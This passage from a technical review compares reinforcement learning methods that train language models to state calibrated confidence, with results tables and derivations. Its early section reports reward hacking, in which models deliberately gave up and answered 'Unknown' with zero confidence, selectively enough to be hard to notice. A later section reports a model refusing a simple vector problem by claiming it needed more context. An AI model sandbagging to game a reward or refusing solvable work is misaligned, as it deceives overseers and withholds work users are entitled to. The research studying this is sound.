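Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward on four datasets. One was HotpotQA-Modified, in which they removed two of the sources at random, so that some questions lacked the information needed to answer them. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
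|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| RLCR | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Logarithmic, full weight | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Logarithmic, weight 0.19 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 20.9 | 65.4 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 31.7 | 29.2 | 61.1 | 19.2 | 64.4 |

Without a correctness reward, both scoring rules drove accuracy to almost zero on every dataset. With a correctness reward, hacking ranged from complete to none. On DeepMath, the model gave up on nearly every problem under both hackable rewards. On HotpotQA-Modified, it gave up more selectively, and the doubled Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

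This selectivity could make hacking hard to notice. If accuracy on easy questions improves during training, overall accuracy can rise even as the model stops trying to solve the hard ones.

An incentive to hack did not always lead to hacking. On the hard BigMath problems, the model was right only about a third of the time, so giving up would have earned a higher reward under the doubled penalty, but its accuracy hardly changed. Tan and colleagues leave the question open, but one possible reason is that the honest reward under this penalty is lowest at a success rate of 25%. A model above that rate can increase its reward either by improving slightly or by giving up altogether, so the outcome may depend on which it happens to try early in training.

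The logarithmic score with the lower weight was safe in these experiments because the model could not state a confidence low enough to benefit from failing on purpose. Failing on purpose gives a higher reward only below a confidence of 1/203, and the lowest confidence the model could state was 1/202.

Tan and colleagues conclude that accuracy was largely similar under the non-hackable rewards and under correctness alone. The hybrid is an exception, losing 20 percentage points on easy DeepMath problems and 13 on hard ones. A non-hackable reward guarantees that the policy with the highest expected reward answers as accurately as it can, but training may not find that policy.

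### Choosing which mistake costs more

All strictly non-hackable rewards have the same best policy, but they charge differently for missing it. Tan and colleagues arrange them on a spectrum, from rewards that are more lenient towards overconfidence to rewards that are more lenient towards underconfidence. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Using their formulas, the expected cost of being 0.2 too high or too low is:

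| Reward | Cost of stating 0.9 | Cost of stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

A reward's position on the spectrum depends on how it weights the quiz thresholds. Overconfidence-k weights each threshold t in proportion to (1 − t)/(1 + kt). When k is large, nearly all the weight is on thresholds close to 0, where almost any answer is worth giving, so the reward approaches one based only on correctness. The hybrid gives more weight than RLCR does to high thresholds, where wrong answers receive the largest penalty.

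Models generally became less overconfident in training as the rewards moved along the spectrum. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which Tan and colleagues attribute to a high rate of badly formatted responses. The trend fits their theory, but the imbalance between the two penalties probably doesn't fully explain it. The rewards at the overconfident end also penalise both kinds of error less. In the example above, Overconfidence-1000 penalises a stated confidence of 0.9 about a tenth as much as RLCR does. Since models tend to start out overconfident, a weak penalty may leave them that way.

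### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then write a confidence between 0 and 1. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs. Answering a question normally requires two of these paragraphs, but a third of the questions lacked one of them and another third lacked both, so low confidence was often appropriate. In a second experiment, they trained the model on 15,000 maths problems.

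They compared RLCR with training on correctness alone, after which they prompted the model for a confidence, and with a separate classifier of the same size that judged the correctness-trained model's answers:

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | | | | |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
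| With classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| **Maths** | | | | | | | |
| Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| With classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| RLCR after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

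RLCR cut calibration error sharply with almost no loss of accuracy on the tasks it trained on. Calibration also improved on other datasets, although an ECE of 0.21 is still high. An average can also hide large differences between datasets. For example, the correctness-trained model gave confidences of 85% to 100% on everything, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where all the methods were right about 90% of the time.

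Most of RLCR's improvement in Brier score on HotpotQA, from 0.37 to 0.21, comes from lowering the average confidence, and only a little comes from giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.621 would already score 0.235. On maths, the classifier had a higher AUROC than plain RLCR but needed a second large model.

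The warm-up was a short round of supervised training on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. It gave the best calibration but lowered accuracy on other datasets to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

The reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis did. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip its analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened its average response from 249 tokens to 113.

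The gains also depended on the model. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.38 when the reward was based on correctness alone. With Qwen3-8B the ECEs were 0.23 and 0.36, and AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58.

### Models that state only a few values

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* offers an explanation for results like the one with Qwen3-8B. Training has little effect on confidence values that a model rarely writes, and most models start by writing a few high ones. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. Throughout training, the model wrote few different values for each question. It mostly shifted probability among a few values it already used often, which can correct the average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones.

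This also limited how much its confidence changed with difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a hard set of problems, than on Math500, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The paper shows that if the stated confidence is always at least δ away from the true probability p, the expected Brier score is at least p(1 − p) + δ². For a question with an even chance of success, a model that never states a confidence below 0.8 scores at least 0.34, while one that states 0.5 scores 0.25. The bound is simple. The useful finding is that RLCR can leave a model miscalibrated in this way, even though its reward favours accurate confidence.

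The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's outcome, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target is 0.6, the same as the success rate, so a model that can't tell right responses from wrong ones should learn to state 0.6, while a model that can learns to state higher confidence for the right ones.

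About 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, because the model solves many questions either every time or never. CalibSFT therefore trains on equal numbers of responses for each target value. It also trains the reasoning only on correct responses, so the model learns to report low confidence in its mistakes without learning to imitate them. The researchers added CalibSFT to five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR. On 16 benchmarks, they report better calibration and AUROC for all five methods, with comparable accuracy.

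### Comparing answers with one another

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that scoring each answer separately is the wrong approach. A user often wants the model to answer as many questions as possible while keeping errors below some limit, and to pass the rest to someone else. Rodriguez and Rohrbach measure this by coverage at 5% risk, which is the largest share of answers a user can accept, starting with the most confident, with at most 5% of the accepted answers wrong.

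The CARE method pools a few hundred answers to different questions and finds the confidence threshold τ that gives the best coverage at a chosen level of risk. It rewards right answers above τ and wrong answers below it, and penalises the reverse, by an amount that grows with the distance from τ. Other rewards encourage the model to use many different confidence values. Coverage at 5% risk on maths was 42.4% with CARE, compared with 0.8% with RLCR. On HotpotQA it was 74.7%, compared with 34.7%.

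These differences are large, but the measure heavily penalises models that state round numbers. Suppose a model states 0.9 for the half of its answers it is most confident in, and 6% of those are wrong. Its coverage at 5% risk is 0, because the user must accept all of those answers or none of them. The gap is smaller when measured by the area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages the error rate over all levels of coverage. On maths, this area is 12.5% for CARE and 19.3% for RLCR (lower is better).

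CARE's full reward also contains a Brier term. Removing it lowered coverage on maths from 42.4% to 40.3%, but accuracy rose from 73.1% to 73.9% and the area under the curve improved slightly. Removing the threshold rewards but keeping the Brier term cut coverage to 16.3%. The Brier term therefore adds little when other rewards already train the ranking. This result doesn't extend to RLCR, where the Brier term is the only part of the reward that depends on confidence.

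The threshold reward doesn't train calibration by itself. If τ is fixed and an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is 2p − 1 times a quantity that rises with the stated confidence. The best confidence is therefore 1 if p is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below, as with the linear rewards. A Brier reward pushes confidences towards p on average. Rodriguez and Rohrbach criticise Brier rewards for pushing confidences to 0 and 1, but this happens only for a single known outcome. In CARE, the rewards for variety counteract the push to 0 and 1. Without the reward that spreads confidences evenly between 0 and 1, coverage fell to 20.1%.

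### Scoring a confidence the model doesn't write

The Brier penalty can also apply to a confidence that comes from the model's internal states. In *When Words Fall Short*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to read each response and estimate from its final hidden state whether the answer was right. This estimator's AUROC was higher than that of the confidence stated by an RLCR-trained model, by 0.161 on HotpotQA and 0.078 on other datasets.

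Xu and colleagues suggest that stated confidence did better in earlier comparisons because the estimators had been trained for too long. When they trained their own estimator for longer, its Brier score on other datasets worsened from 0.184 to 0.258, even as it kept improving on the training data.

Their method, IPoET, puts the estimator's confidence s into RLCR's reward in place of a written number (z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one):

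reward = z − (s − z)², plus a reward for correct formatting

Each round of training updates the policy while the estimator stays fixed, then updates the estimator on the new policy's responses. The policy can raise its reward by answering correctly more often, or by reasoning in a way that makes its mistakes easier for the estimator to detect. Making wrong answers look convincing doesn't raise the reward, because the penalty depends on whether the answer is right.

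IPoET had the best AUROC and Brier score in all four combinations of training data and model, but most of its advantage over RLCR came from using an estimator at all. Compared with an estimator trained on the responses of a model trained with an ordinary correctness reward, IPoET improved AUROC by at most 0.043 and the Brier score by at most 0.015.

### Abstention as a two-level report

Letting a model say "I don't know" is the coarsest way to have it report confidence, because it can only report whether it is confident enough to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention λ. If p is the model's confidence that its answer is right, it can expect to earn p on average by answering, so it should abstain when p is below λ. An abstention therefore shows that p is below λ but not by how much.

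Damani and colleagues trained a model this way with λ = 0.5 and then asked it to write down its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, only slightly better than the 0.37 of a model rewarded for correctness alone. They add that abstaining can hold back learning, because a model that has stopped attempting hard questions can't discover how to solve them. The reward also gives the model no incentive to make partial progress on these questions. If it can earn 0.5 by abstaining, raising its chance of success from 0.1 to 0.4 gains it nothing, whereas under RLCR its expected reward would rise from 0.01 to 0.16.

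GRPO's normalisation also creates the same problem that ConfClip has with hesitant wrong answers. In a group of three wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets as large an advantage as a lone correct answer would, whether λ is 0.5 or 0.01.

*UCPO* attributes both excessive caution and overconfidence to this kind of bias in the advantage, and to fixed rewards for expressing uncertainty. It normalises definite answers and expressions of uncertainty separately, so that they no longer share a baseline. It also adjusts the reward for uncertainty during training, according to the model's current capability and the question's difficulty. The drawback is that "I don't know" no longer corresponds to one level of confidence. With a fixed λ, it means that the chance of being right is below λ, but this threshold changes when λ varies between questions.

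## Training calibration separately, and whether it conflicts with accuracy

RLCR trains the answer and the confidence with a single reward, so every token in a response is rewarded or penalised for both. Other methods train the two separately, often on the grounds that accuracy and calibration conflict, although one of these methods comes with a proof that they never do.

### C2GSPG

Liu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *C2GSPG*, measure confidence as ConfClip does, by the geometric mean c of a response's token probabilities. They add a cross-entropy term that pulls c towards the outcome z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each response, training maximises

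A · log c + β · [ z · log c + (1 − z) · log(1 − c) ], where A = (z − m) / (1 − c)

Here m is the group's success rate and β is the weight of the calibration term. The software treats the c inside A as a constant. Differentiating gives the weight on the response's gradient:

(z − m) / (1 − c) + β · (z − c) / (1 − c)

In the standard group of four, m is 0.5 and the two parts are:

| Response | Policy term | Calibration term, before multiplying by β |
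|---|---|---|
| A, correct, 0.9 | +5 | +1 |
| B, correct, 0.6 | +1.25 | +1 |
| C, wrong, 0.9 | −5 | −9 |
| D, wrong, 0.6 | −1.25 | −1.5 |

If every token in a response has probability c, the policy term pushes equally hard on the logits of A and B, even though it gives confident responses four times the weight of hesitant ones. The push on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Dividing by 1 − c cancels this factor exactly, so the total push on each logit is proportional to (z − m) + β · (z − c). The calibration term corrects the confident error C the most, and gives the hesitant success B more credit than A.

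The calibration term uses cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, but it is a weaker target for the model's confidence than this suggests, because the policy also generates the responses being scored. The following argument is original to this report. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a policy's own responses, because making some responses more likely makes others less likely. If the responses are equally long, weighting them all equally therefore has no effect on average.

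Suppose a model assigns 0.95 confidence to every response and is right 60% of the time, with nothing to show which responses are right. The calibration term then has an average weight of (0.6 − 0.95)/0.05 = −7 for every response, and because the weights are equal, their effects cancel out. On the first update from a fresh batch, the term can train the model to rank right responses above wrong ones, but it doesn't lower confidence that is uniformly too high. This fits a later test by Ma and colleagues, in which C2GSPG improved AUROC from GRPO's 0.749 to 0.815 but lowered ECE only from 0.263 to 0.230.

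The geometric mean is also an odd quantity to match to a success rate. To be calibrated on problems it solves 10% of the time, a model would have to write text as unpredictable as a choice between ten equally likely tokens at every step.

Liu and colleagues report their best results on Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles. Over five runs with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, average accuracy was 79.0% with C2GSPG, 38.1% with GRPO and 56.6% with the strongest alternative. ECE was 0.126 with C2GSPG and 0.497 with GRPO. Since accuracy was 0.41 higher than with GRPO and ECE was 0.37 lower, the gain in accuracy could account for the whole improvement in calibration.

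### DCPO

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, trains a stated confidence. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a special marker, then a number between 0 and 1. The reasoning and answer tokens get the usual GRPO advantage for correctness, while the confidence tokens get an advantage based on a second reward:

confidence reward = −| stated confidence − target |

target = λ · (group's success rate) + (1 − λ) · z

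GRPO's normalisation applies to each reward separately, and a mask restricts each advantage to its own tokens. A badly formatted response costs 1 point, and the share of such responses fell from 1.6% to about 0.2% during training. With λ = 0.5, the setting used in the main experiments, the standard group of four looks like this:

| Response | Target | Confidence reward | Advantage for reasoning and answer | Advantage for confidence |
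|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct, 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.15 | +1 | +0.86 |
| B, correct, 0.6 | 0.75 | −0.15 | +1 | +0.86 |
| C, wrong, 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.65 | −1 | −1.59 |
| D, wrong, 0.6 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −1 | −0.12 |

The confident error C gets by far the largest penalty, but only on its confidence tokens. Its reasoning gets the same penalty as D's.

The group's success rate makes the target less noisy, because the variance of an average over G responses is 1/G of the variance of a single outcome. The response's own outcome gives the model a reason to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Ma and colleagues varied the mixture and averaged the results over five maths benchmarks:

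| λ | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (own outcome only) | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| 1 (group's success rate only) | 60.5% | 0.209 |

The paper's Theorem 5.1 states that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the average stated confidence will equal the success rate. DCPO's confidence reward uses the absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a question but can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In a large group, the target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. Stating 0.6 gives an average error of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24, while stating 0.8 gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The best confidence is therefore 0.8, which is too high. With a success rate of 40%, it would be 0.2, which is too low. Using the squared error instead would fix this, because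 it is minimised by stating the average target, which always equals the success rate.

### CoCA

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, have the model state its confidence before it starts to answer. At that point there is no response to judge, so the right target is the model's chance of success on the question. Their method, CoCA, estimates this by the group's success rate and uses a squared error:

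confidence reward = −(stated confidence − group's success rate)²

As in DCPO, each reward has its own advantage, which is applied only to that reward's tokens. In the standard group, the target is 0.5 for all four responses. The confidence tokens therefore get an advantage of −1 in the two responses that state 0.9 and +1 in the two that state 0.6, whether or not the answers are correct.

A target averaged over a group also reduces a problem that Bereket and Leskovec found with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In their example, the division gave a prediction of 0.9 an expected advantage of +0.4 when the true probability was 0.7. Suppose a model succeeds on a question 70% of the time, and two responses in a group of four state 0.7 and two state 0.9. The two responses closer to the group's success rate each get an advantage of +1, and the other two get −1. The success rate is closer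 to 0.9 only if all four responses are right, which happens 24% of the time. The expected advantage of stating 0.9 is then 0.24 − 0.76 = −0.52, so the division no longer favours overconfidence in this case.

CoCA has the model state its confidence before it answers, so on maths problems the confidence was available after about 10 tokens, compared with 840 for RLCR and 9,549 for a majority vote over several answers. An application could use it to send hard questions to a stronger model without first generating an answer.

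Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on maths and compared CoCA with a probe that reads the hidden states of a model trained on correctness alone. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| | Maths | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, correctness only | 50.2% | 76.6% | 31.4% |
| Accuracy, CoCA | 47.9% | 76.6% | 28.9% |
| AUROC, probe | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
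| AUROC, CoCA | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| ECE, probe | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| ECE, CoCA | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The probe was better at ranking the model's chances of being right on maths, but CoCA's ranking held up better on subjects outside the training data. On both maths and factual questions, CoCA was about two points less accurate than training on correctness alone. The two smaller models also lost about two points on maths.

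### Companion Confidence Calibration

In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (September 2026), Ni, Bi and colleagues took confidence out of the policy altogether. They argue that a model needs reinforcement learning to search for good solutions, but that confidence should be trained differently. Once the verifier has checked a response, the outcome is known, and a network can learn to predict it through ordinary supervised learning.

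Companion Confidence Calibration (CoCal) trains the policy with plain GRPO and stores each response's hidden states and outcome. A network with four hidden layers then learns to predict the outcome by minimising the squared error. Its input combines the hidden state at the last token with the average hidden state over all tokens. The network trains on the responses in the order the policy produced them, so it learns from early mistakes that the finished policy no longer makes.

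In a second version, the target for a right answer is the group's success rate instead of 1, while the target for a wrong answer stays at 0. This should make the network underconfident. If the success rate is p and the network can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the average target is p², or 0.36 for a success rate of 0.6. On the maths benchmarks, this version's average confidence was 0.593, compared with 0.644 for the ordinary version and an accuracy of 0.638.

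Ni and colleagues tested the ordinary version of CoCal on Qwen3-8B and the same five maths benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used. It had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.139 and 0.831 for DCPO. They also trained an identical network on fresh responses from the finished policy, and it had an ECE of 0.120 and an AUROC of 0.872. This second network needed 14 hours of extra sampling on one GPU, whereas CoCal's network trained in about 15 seconds on existing data. CoCal's advantage over the second network was larger on factual questions, which neither network had seen in training. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of mistakes in CoCal's data.

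### Two claims that seem to contradict each other

Liu and colleagues state in Proposition 3.1 that when rewards are 1 or 0, the terms z − m and z − c in the two parts of C2GSPG's update always have the same sign. This is true because a right answer has z = 1, which is above both the group's success rate m and the response's confidence c, and a wrong answer has z = 0, which is below both. Liu and colleagues conclude that policy optimisation and calibration work together.

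In Proposition 4.2, Ma and colleagues state that the gradients for accuracy and calibration oppose each other whenever a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. They use this to explain why RLCR and C2GSPG were less accurate than GRPO in their experiments.

The two propositions could both be true of the same model because they compare confidence with different things. For example, a model might answer a question correctly half the time, with a confidence of 0.9 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong. Proposition 3.1 compares each response's confidence with its own outcome, so the confidence of a right answer should rise from 0.9 towards 1. Proposition 4.2 compares the average confidence on the question, 0.8, with the average accuracy, 0.5, so the average confidence should fall. One way to lower it is to produce fewer of the 0.9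 responses, which are the right ones.

Proposition 3.1 no longer holds when rewards can take intermediate values. The Knights and Knaves puzzles have rewards of −3, −1, −0.5 and 3, which C2GSPG converts to about 0, 0.05, 0.18 and 1. If the group's average reward is 0.1 and the model's confidence is 0.8, a response with a reward of 0.18 is above the average but below the confidence, so the policy term makes it more likely while the calibration term makes it less likely. C2GSPG drops the calibration term in such cases. With a plain linear conversion and without this rule, accuracy on the puzzles was 63.0% instead of 79.0%, and ECE was 0.226 instead of 0.126, although accuracy varied by 7 to 9 points between runs.

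### Testing the proof of conflict

Let R be the correctness of a response, 1 or 0, and φ its confidence. Let r and c now be the averages of R and φ over the policy's responses to one question. Ma and colleagues define the calibration objective as −ℓ(c, r), where ℓ is a loss that grows as c rises above r. They calculate the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of r, which is negative if improving one makes the other worse. They take this inner product in the Fisher metric, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities.

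In this metric the inner product takes a simple form. If a training term gives each response a weight w, the inner product of its gradient with the accuracy gradient is Cov(R, w). (This is exact if the policy can adjust the probability of each response separately, which the proof assumes without stating it.) With a squared loss, the proof's result comes to

−2(c − r) · Cov(R, φ)

which is negative under the two conditions of the proposition.

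The appendix, however, defines the loss as a function of both the average confidence and the policy's current accuracy. A change in the policy changes both, but the proof differentiates only the first. Including the second gives a different result, which is this report's own working:

−2(c − r) · ( Cov(R, φ) − Var(R) )

For an overconfident model, this is negative only if the covariance exceeds the variance of correctness, which can't happen under the paper's definitions. Because R is 1 or 0, the variance is r(1 − r), and the covariance is r(1 − r) times the difference between the average confidence of right answers and that of wrong ones. That difference can't be more than 1 because φ lies between 0 and 1. Accuracy and calibration therefore never conflict in this case.

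The example shows why, since an overconfident model can become better calibrated by becoming more accurate. The covariance is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and the variance is 0.25, so the proof's formula gives −0.03 and the full formula gives +0.12. If accuracy improves from 50% to 60%, average confidence rises only from 0.80 to 0.82, so the gap between them narrows from 0.30 to 0.22.

The proposition still holds if the target is held fixed. An update that lowers average confidence towards a constant works partly by making confident responses rarer, which are more often correct. Whether this matters for a particular method depends on what the method compares confidence with. The table applies several calibration terms to the same example. A term opposes accuracy if it gives the wrong answer the higher weight. Only the order within each row matters, because the terms have different scales.

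| Calibration term | Weight of right answer, 0.9 | Weight of wrong answer, 0.7 | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, fixed accuracy target | −0.54 | −0.42 | Opposes |
| Average confidence, moving accuracy target | +0.06 | −0.42 | Supports |
| Squared error from the group's success rate, on all tokens | −0.16 | −0.04 | Opposes |
| Squared error from the response's own outcome (RLCR) | −0.01 | −0.49 | Supports |
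| C2GSPG's calibration term | +1 | −2.33 | Supports |

Calibration and accuracy conflict when a method scores whole responses against the group's success rate, which is a good reason to apply such a reward only to the confidence tokens. But RLCR and C2GSPG, the two methods that Ma and colleagues criticise, compare each response with its own outcome. Their calibration terms support accuracy when the model is overconfident, as this one is.

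RLCR's Brier term can also oppose accuracy when every response has the same confidence. If that confidence is below 0.5, the term favours wrong answers, whether or not the model is overconfident. This creates the incentive to fail deliberately, which RLCR's correctness reward is just large enough to outweigh.

The losses in accuracy must have another cause. RLCR only weakly rewards improvement on hard questions, as the previous section showed. It also makes the credit for reasoning noisier. If a model writes the same correct solution twice but states a confidence of 0.9 the first time and 0.6 the second, RLCR gives the two solutions different advantages, while DCPO gives them the same one.

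C2GSPG shows a trade-off of its own. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths with three values of β and averaged the results over six benchmarks:

| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.8% | 0.501 |
| C2GSPG, β = 0.01 | 44.6% | 0.491 |
| C2GSPG, β = 0.1 | 44.3% | 0.481 |
| C2GSPG, β = 0.5 | 43.4% | 0.464 |

Accuracy fell by about one point as β rose, but it stayed above GRPO's throughout. Liu and colleagues argue that the drop doesn't contradict Proposition 3.1, because two terms with the same sign add up to a larger step, and steps that are too large harm training. Repeating the runs with a lower learning rate would test this explanation.

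Another possible explanation is that responses share parameters, so the terms can disagree when summed over a group even though they agree for each response. In a group with one right answer at 0.9 and one wrong answer at 0.8, the policy term's weights are +5 and −2.5, which add up to +2.5, and the calibration term's are +1 and −4, which add up to −3. A change that made both responses more predictable by the same amount would therefore improve the policy term but worsen the calibration term.

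### What separation costs and what it protects

Training calibration separately needs little extra computation. DCPO's responses averaged 1,292 tokens, compared with 1,300 for GRPO. CoCal's network takes 0.2 milliseconds per response, while generating the response takes 372 milliseconds. But the network needs the model's hidden states, so users with only text access to the model can't run it. It also doesn't improve the confidence that the model itself writes.

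A greater drawback is that confidence training can no longer improve the reasoning. RLCR gives a higher reward when a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so it favours reasoning that includes a check to reveal which answers are doubtful. DCPO, CoCA and CoCal can still train a model to report its uncertainty, but they reward the reasoning for such a check only if it also makes more answers right.

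A confidence reward that can improve a model's reasoning can also damage it. Li and colleagues trained a model on correctness, then on the confidence reward alone, applying that reward to the whole response. The confidence reward rose while the responses became much shorter. When asked to solve a simple problem about parallel vectors, the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context. Applying the confidence reward only to the confidence tokens would not have rewarded the refusal itself. But the second stage had no correctness reward, so this run doesn't show that a combined reward would fail in the same way.

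The direct comparisons disagree about whether separation protects accuracy. When Ma and colleagues removed it from DCPO, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. Li and colleagues compared CoCA with a version that applied both rewards to the whole response:

| | Maths | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, separate rewards | 49.9% | 77.5% | 29.0% |
| Accuracy, combined rewards | 52.8% | 77.4% | 29.2% |
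| ECE, separate rewards | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| ECE, combined rewards | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

On maths, the only subject in the training data, the combined version was more accurate and better calibrated than the separate version. With separation, calibration transferred better to other subjects, especially code. The combined version scores whole responses against the group's success rate, the case in which Proposition 4.2 predicts a conflict. But since the model states its confidence before it answers, right and wrong answers to the same question probably have similar confidence. The covariance would then be close to zero and the conflict very weak.

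Restricting each advantage to its own tokens doesn't fully isolate the two objectives either, because the same parameters generate all the tokens. When Ma and colleagues set λ to 0, they changed only the confidence reward, which isn't applied to the answer tokens, but accuracy was still two points lower than at λ = 0.5. The difference could be due to interference through the shared parameters or random variation between runs.

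CoCal can't change the policy's accuracy, because it trains the policy with plain GRPO. When Ni and colleagues trained DCPO themselves, its average accuracy was 58.8%, five points below GRPO's 63.8%, whereas Ma and colleagues had found almost no difference. Much of this gap may come from asking the model to state its confidence along with its answer. When Ni and colleagues prompted the GRPO model to do this, its accuracy fell to 60.2%, only 1.4 points above DCPO's.

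## What the comparisons measure and show

A confidence-aware method can improve a model in four ways. The model may be right more often per attempt, or it may solve more problems at least once in many attempts (coverage, measured by Pass@k). It may give higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones (measured by AUROC), or its confidence may better match how often it is right (measured by ECE and the Brier score). A method can improve one of these and worsen another.

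### Four kinds of success

Suppose a model attempts an easy problem and a hard problem many times each. Before training, it solves the easy one 60% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, and always outputs a confidence of 0.35. After training, it solves the easy one 90% of the time and never solves the hard one. It now outputs a confidence of 0.99 on the easy problem and 0.8 on the hard one.

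| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per attempt | 35% | 45% |
| Pass@32 | 98% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.445 |
| Brier score | 0.23 | 0.37 |

Accuracy and ranking have improved, but coverage has halved, and the model is now 80% confident on a problem it always gets wrong. The gain in AUROC comes entirely from comparing answers to different problems, because every attempt at the same problem has the same confidence.

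Four papers that test several methods under a shared training recipe each report only some of these measures. Three of them introduced methods covered earlier: SCARL, CAPO and DCPO. The fourth is by Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, whose method builds on RLCR. Their main results include:

| Tests of | Accuracy per attempt | Coverage | Ranking | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCARL | Yes | Pass@32 | Cohen's d, during training | No |
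| CAPO | Yes | No | AUROC within each question | No |
| DCPO | Yes | No | AUROC over all answers | ECE |
| RL-ARC | Yes | No | AUROC over all answers | ECE and Brier score |

The tests of SCARL and CAPO compare ways of adjusting the reward or advantage, while the tests of DCPO and RL-ARC mostly compare calibration targets. These tests therefore can't show whether SCARL leaves a model better calibrated than RLCR does, or whether RLCR reduces coverage. The DCPO tests come closest to a direct comparison because they include C2GSPG, but C2GSPG combines a confidence weight with a calibration target.

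### Accuracy and coverage

Ke and colleagues compared SCARL with eight other methods, training each for 150 steps on the same maths problems. Three of the eight also use the model's uncertainty. Entropy Advantage Shaping adds a bonus for tokens chosen when the model was unsure what to write next. SEED-GRPO reduces the advantages on questions where the model's answers disagree. UCAS adjusts the advantage according to how certain the model was and penalises overly certain tokens. The average Pass@32 scores over five maths benchmarks were:

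| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.5 | 46.6 |
| GRPO | 66.0 | 54.5 |
| DAPO | 67.1 | 55.8 |
| GSPO | 66.2 | 56.4 |
| SAPO | 67.0 | 55.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 66.9 | 55.6 |
| Entropy Advantage Shaping | 64.7 | 55.4 |
| SEED-GRPO | 67.0 | 55.2 |
| UCAS | 59.9 | 48.1 |
| DAPO with SCARL | 69.5 | 58.0 |

Using confidence doesn't guarantee an improvement. UCAS did much worse than plain GRPO on both models, even though Ke and colleagues tried two configurations and reported the better one.

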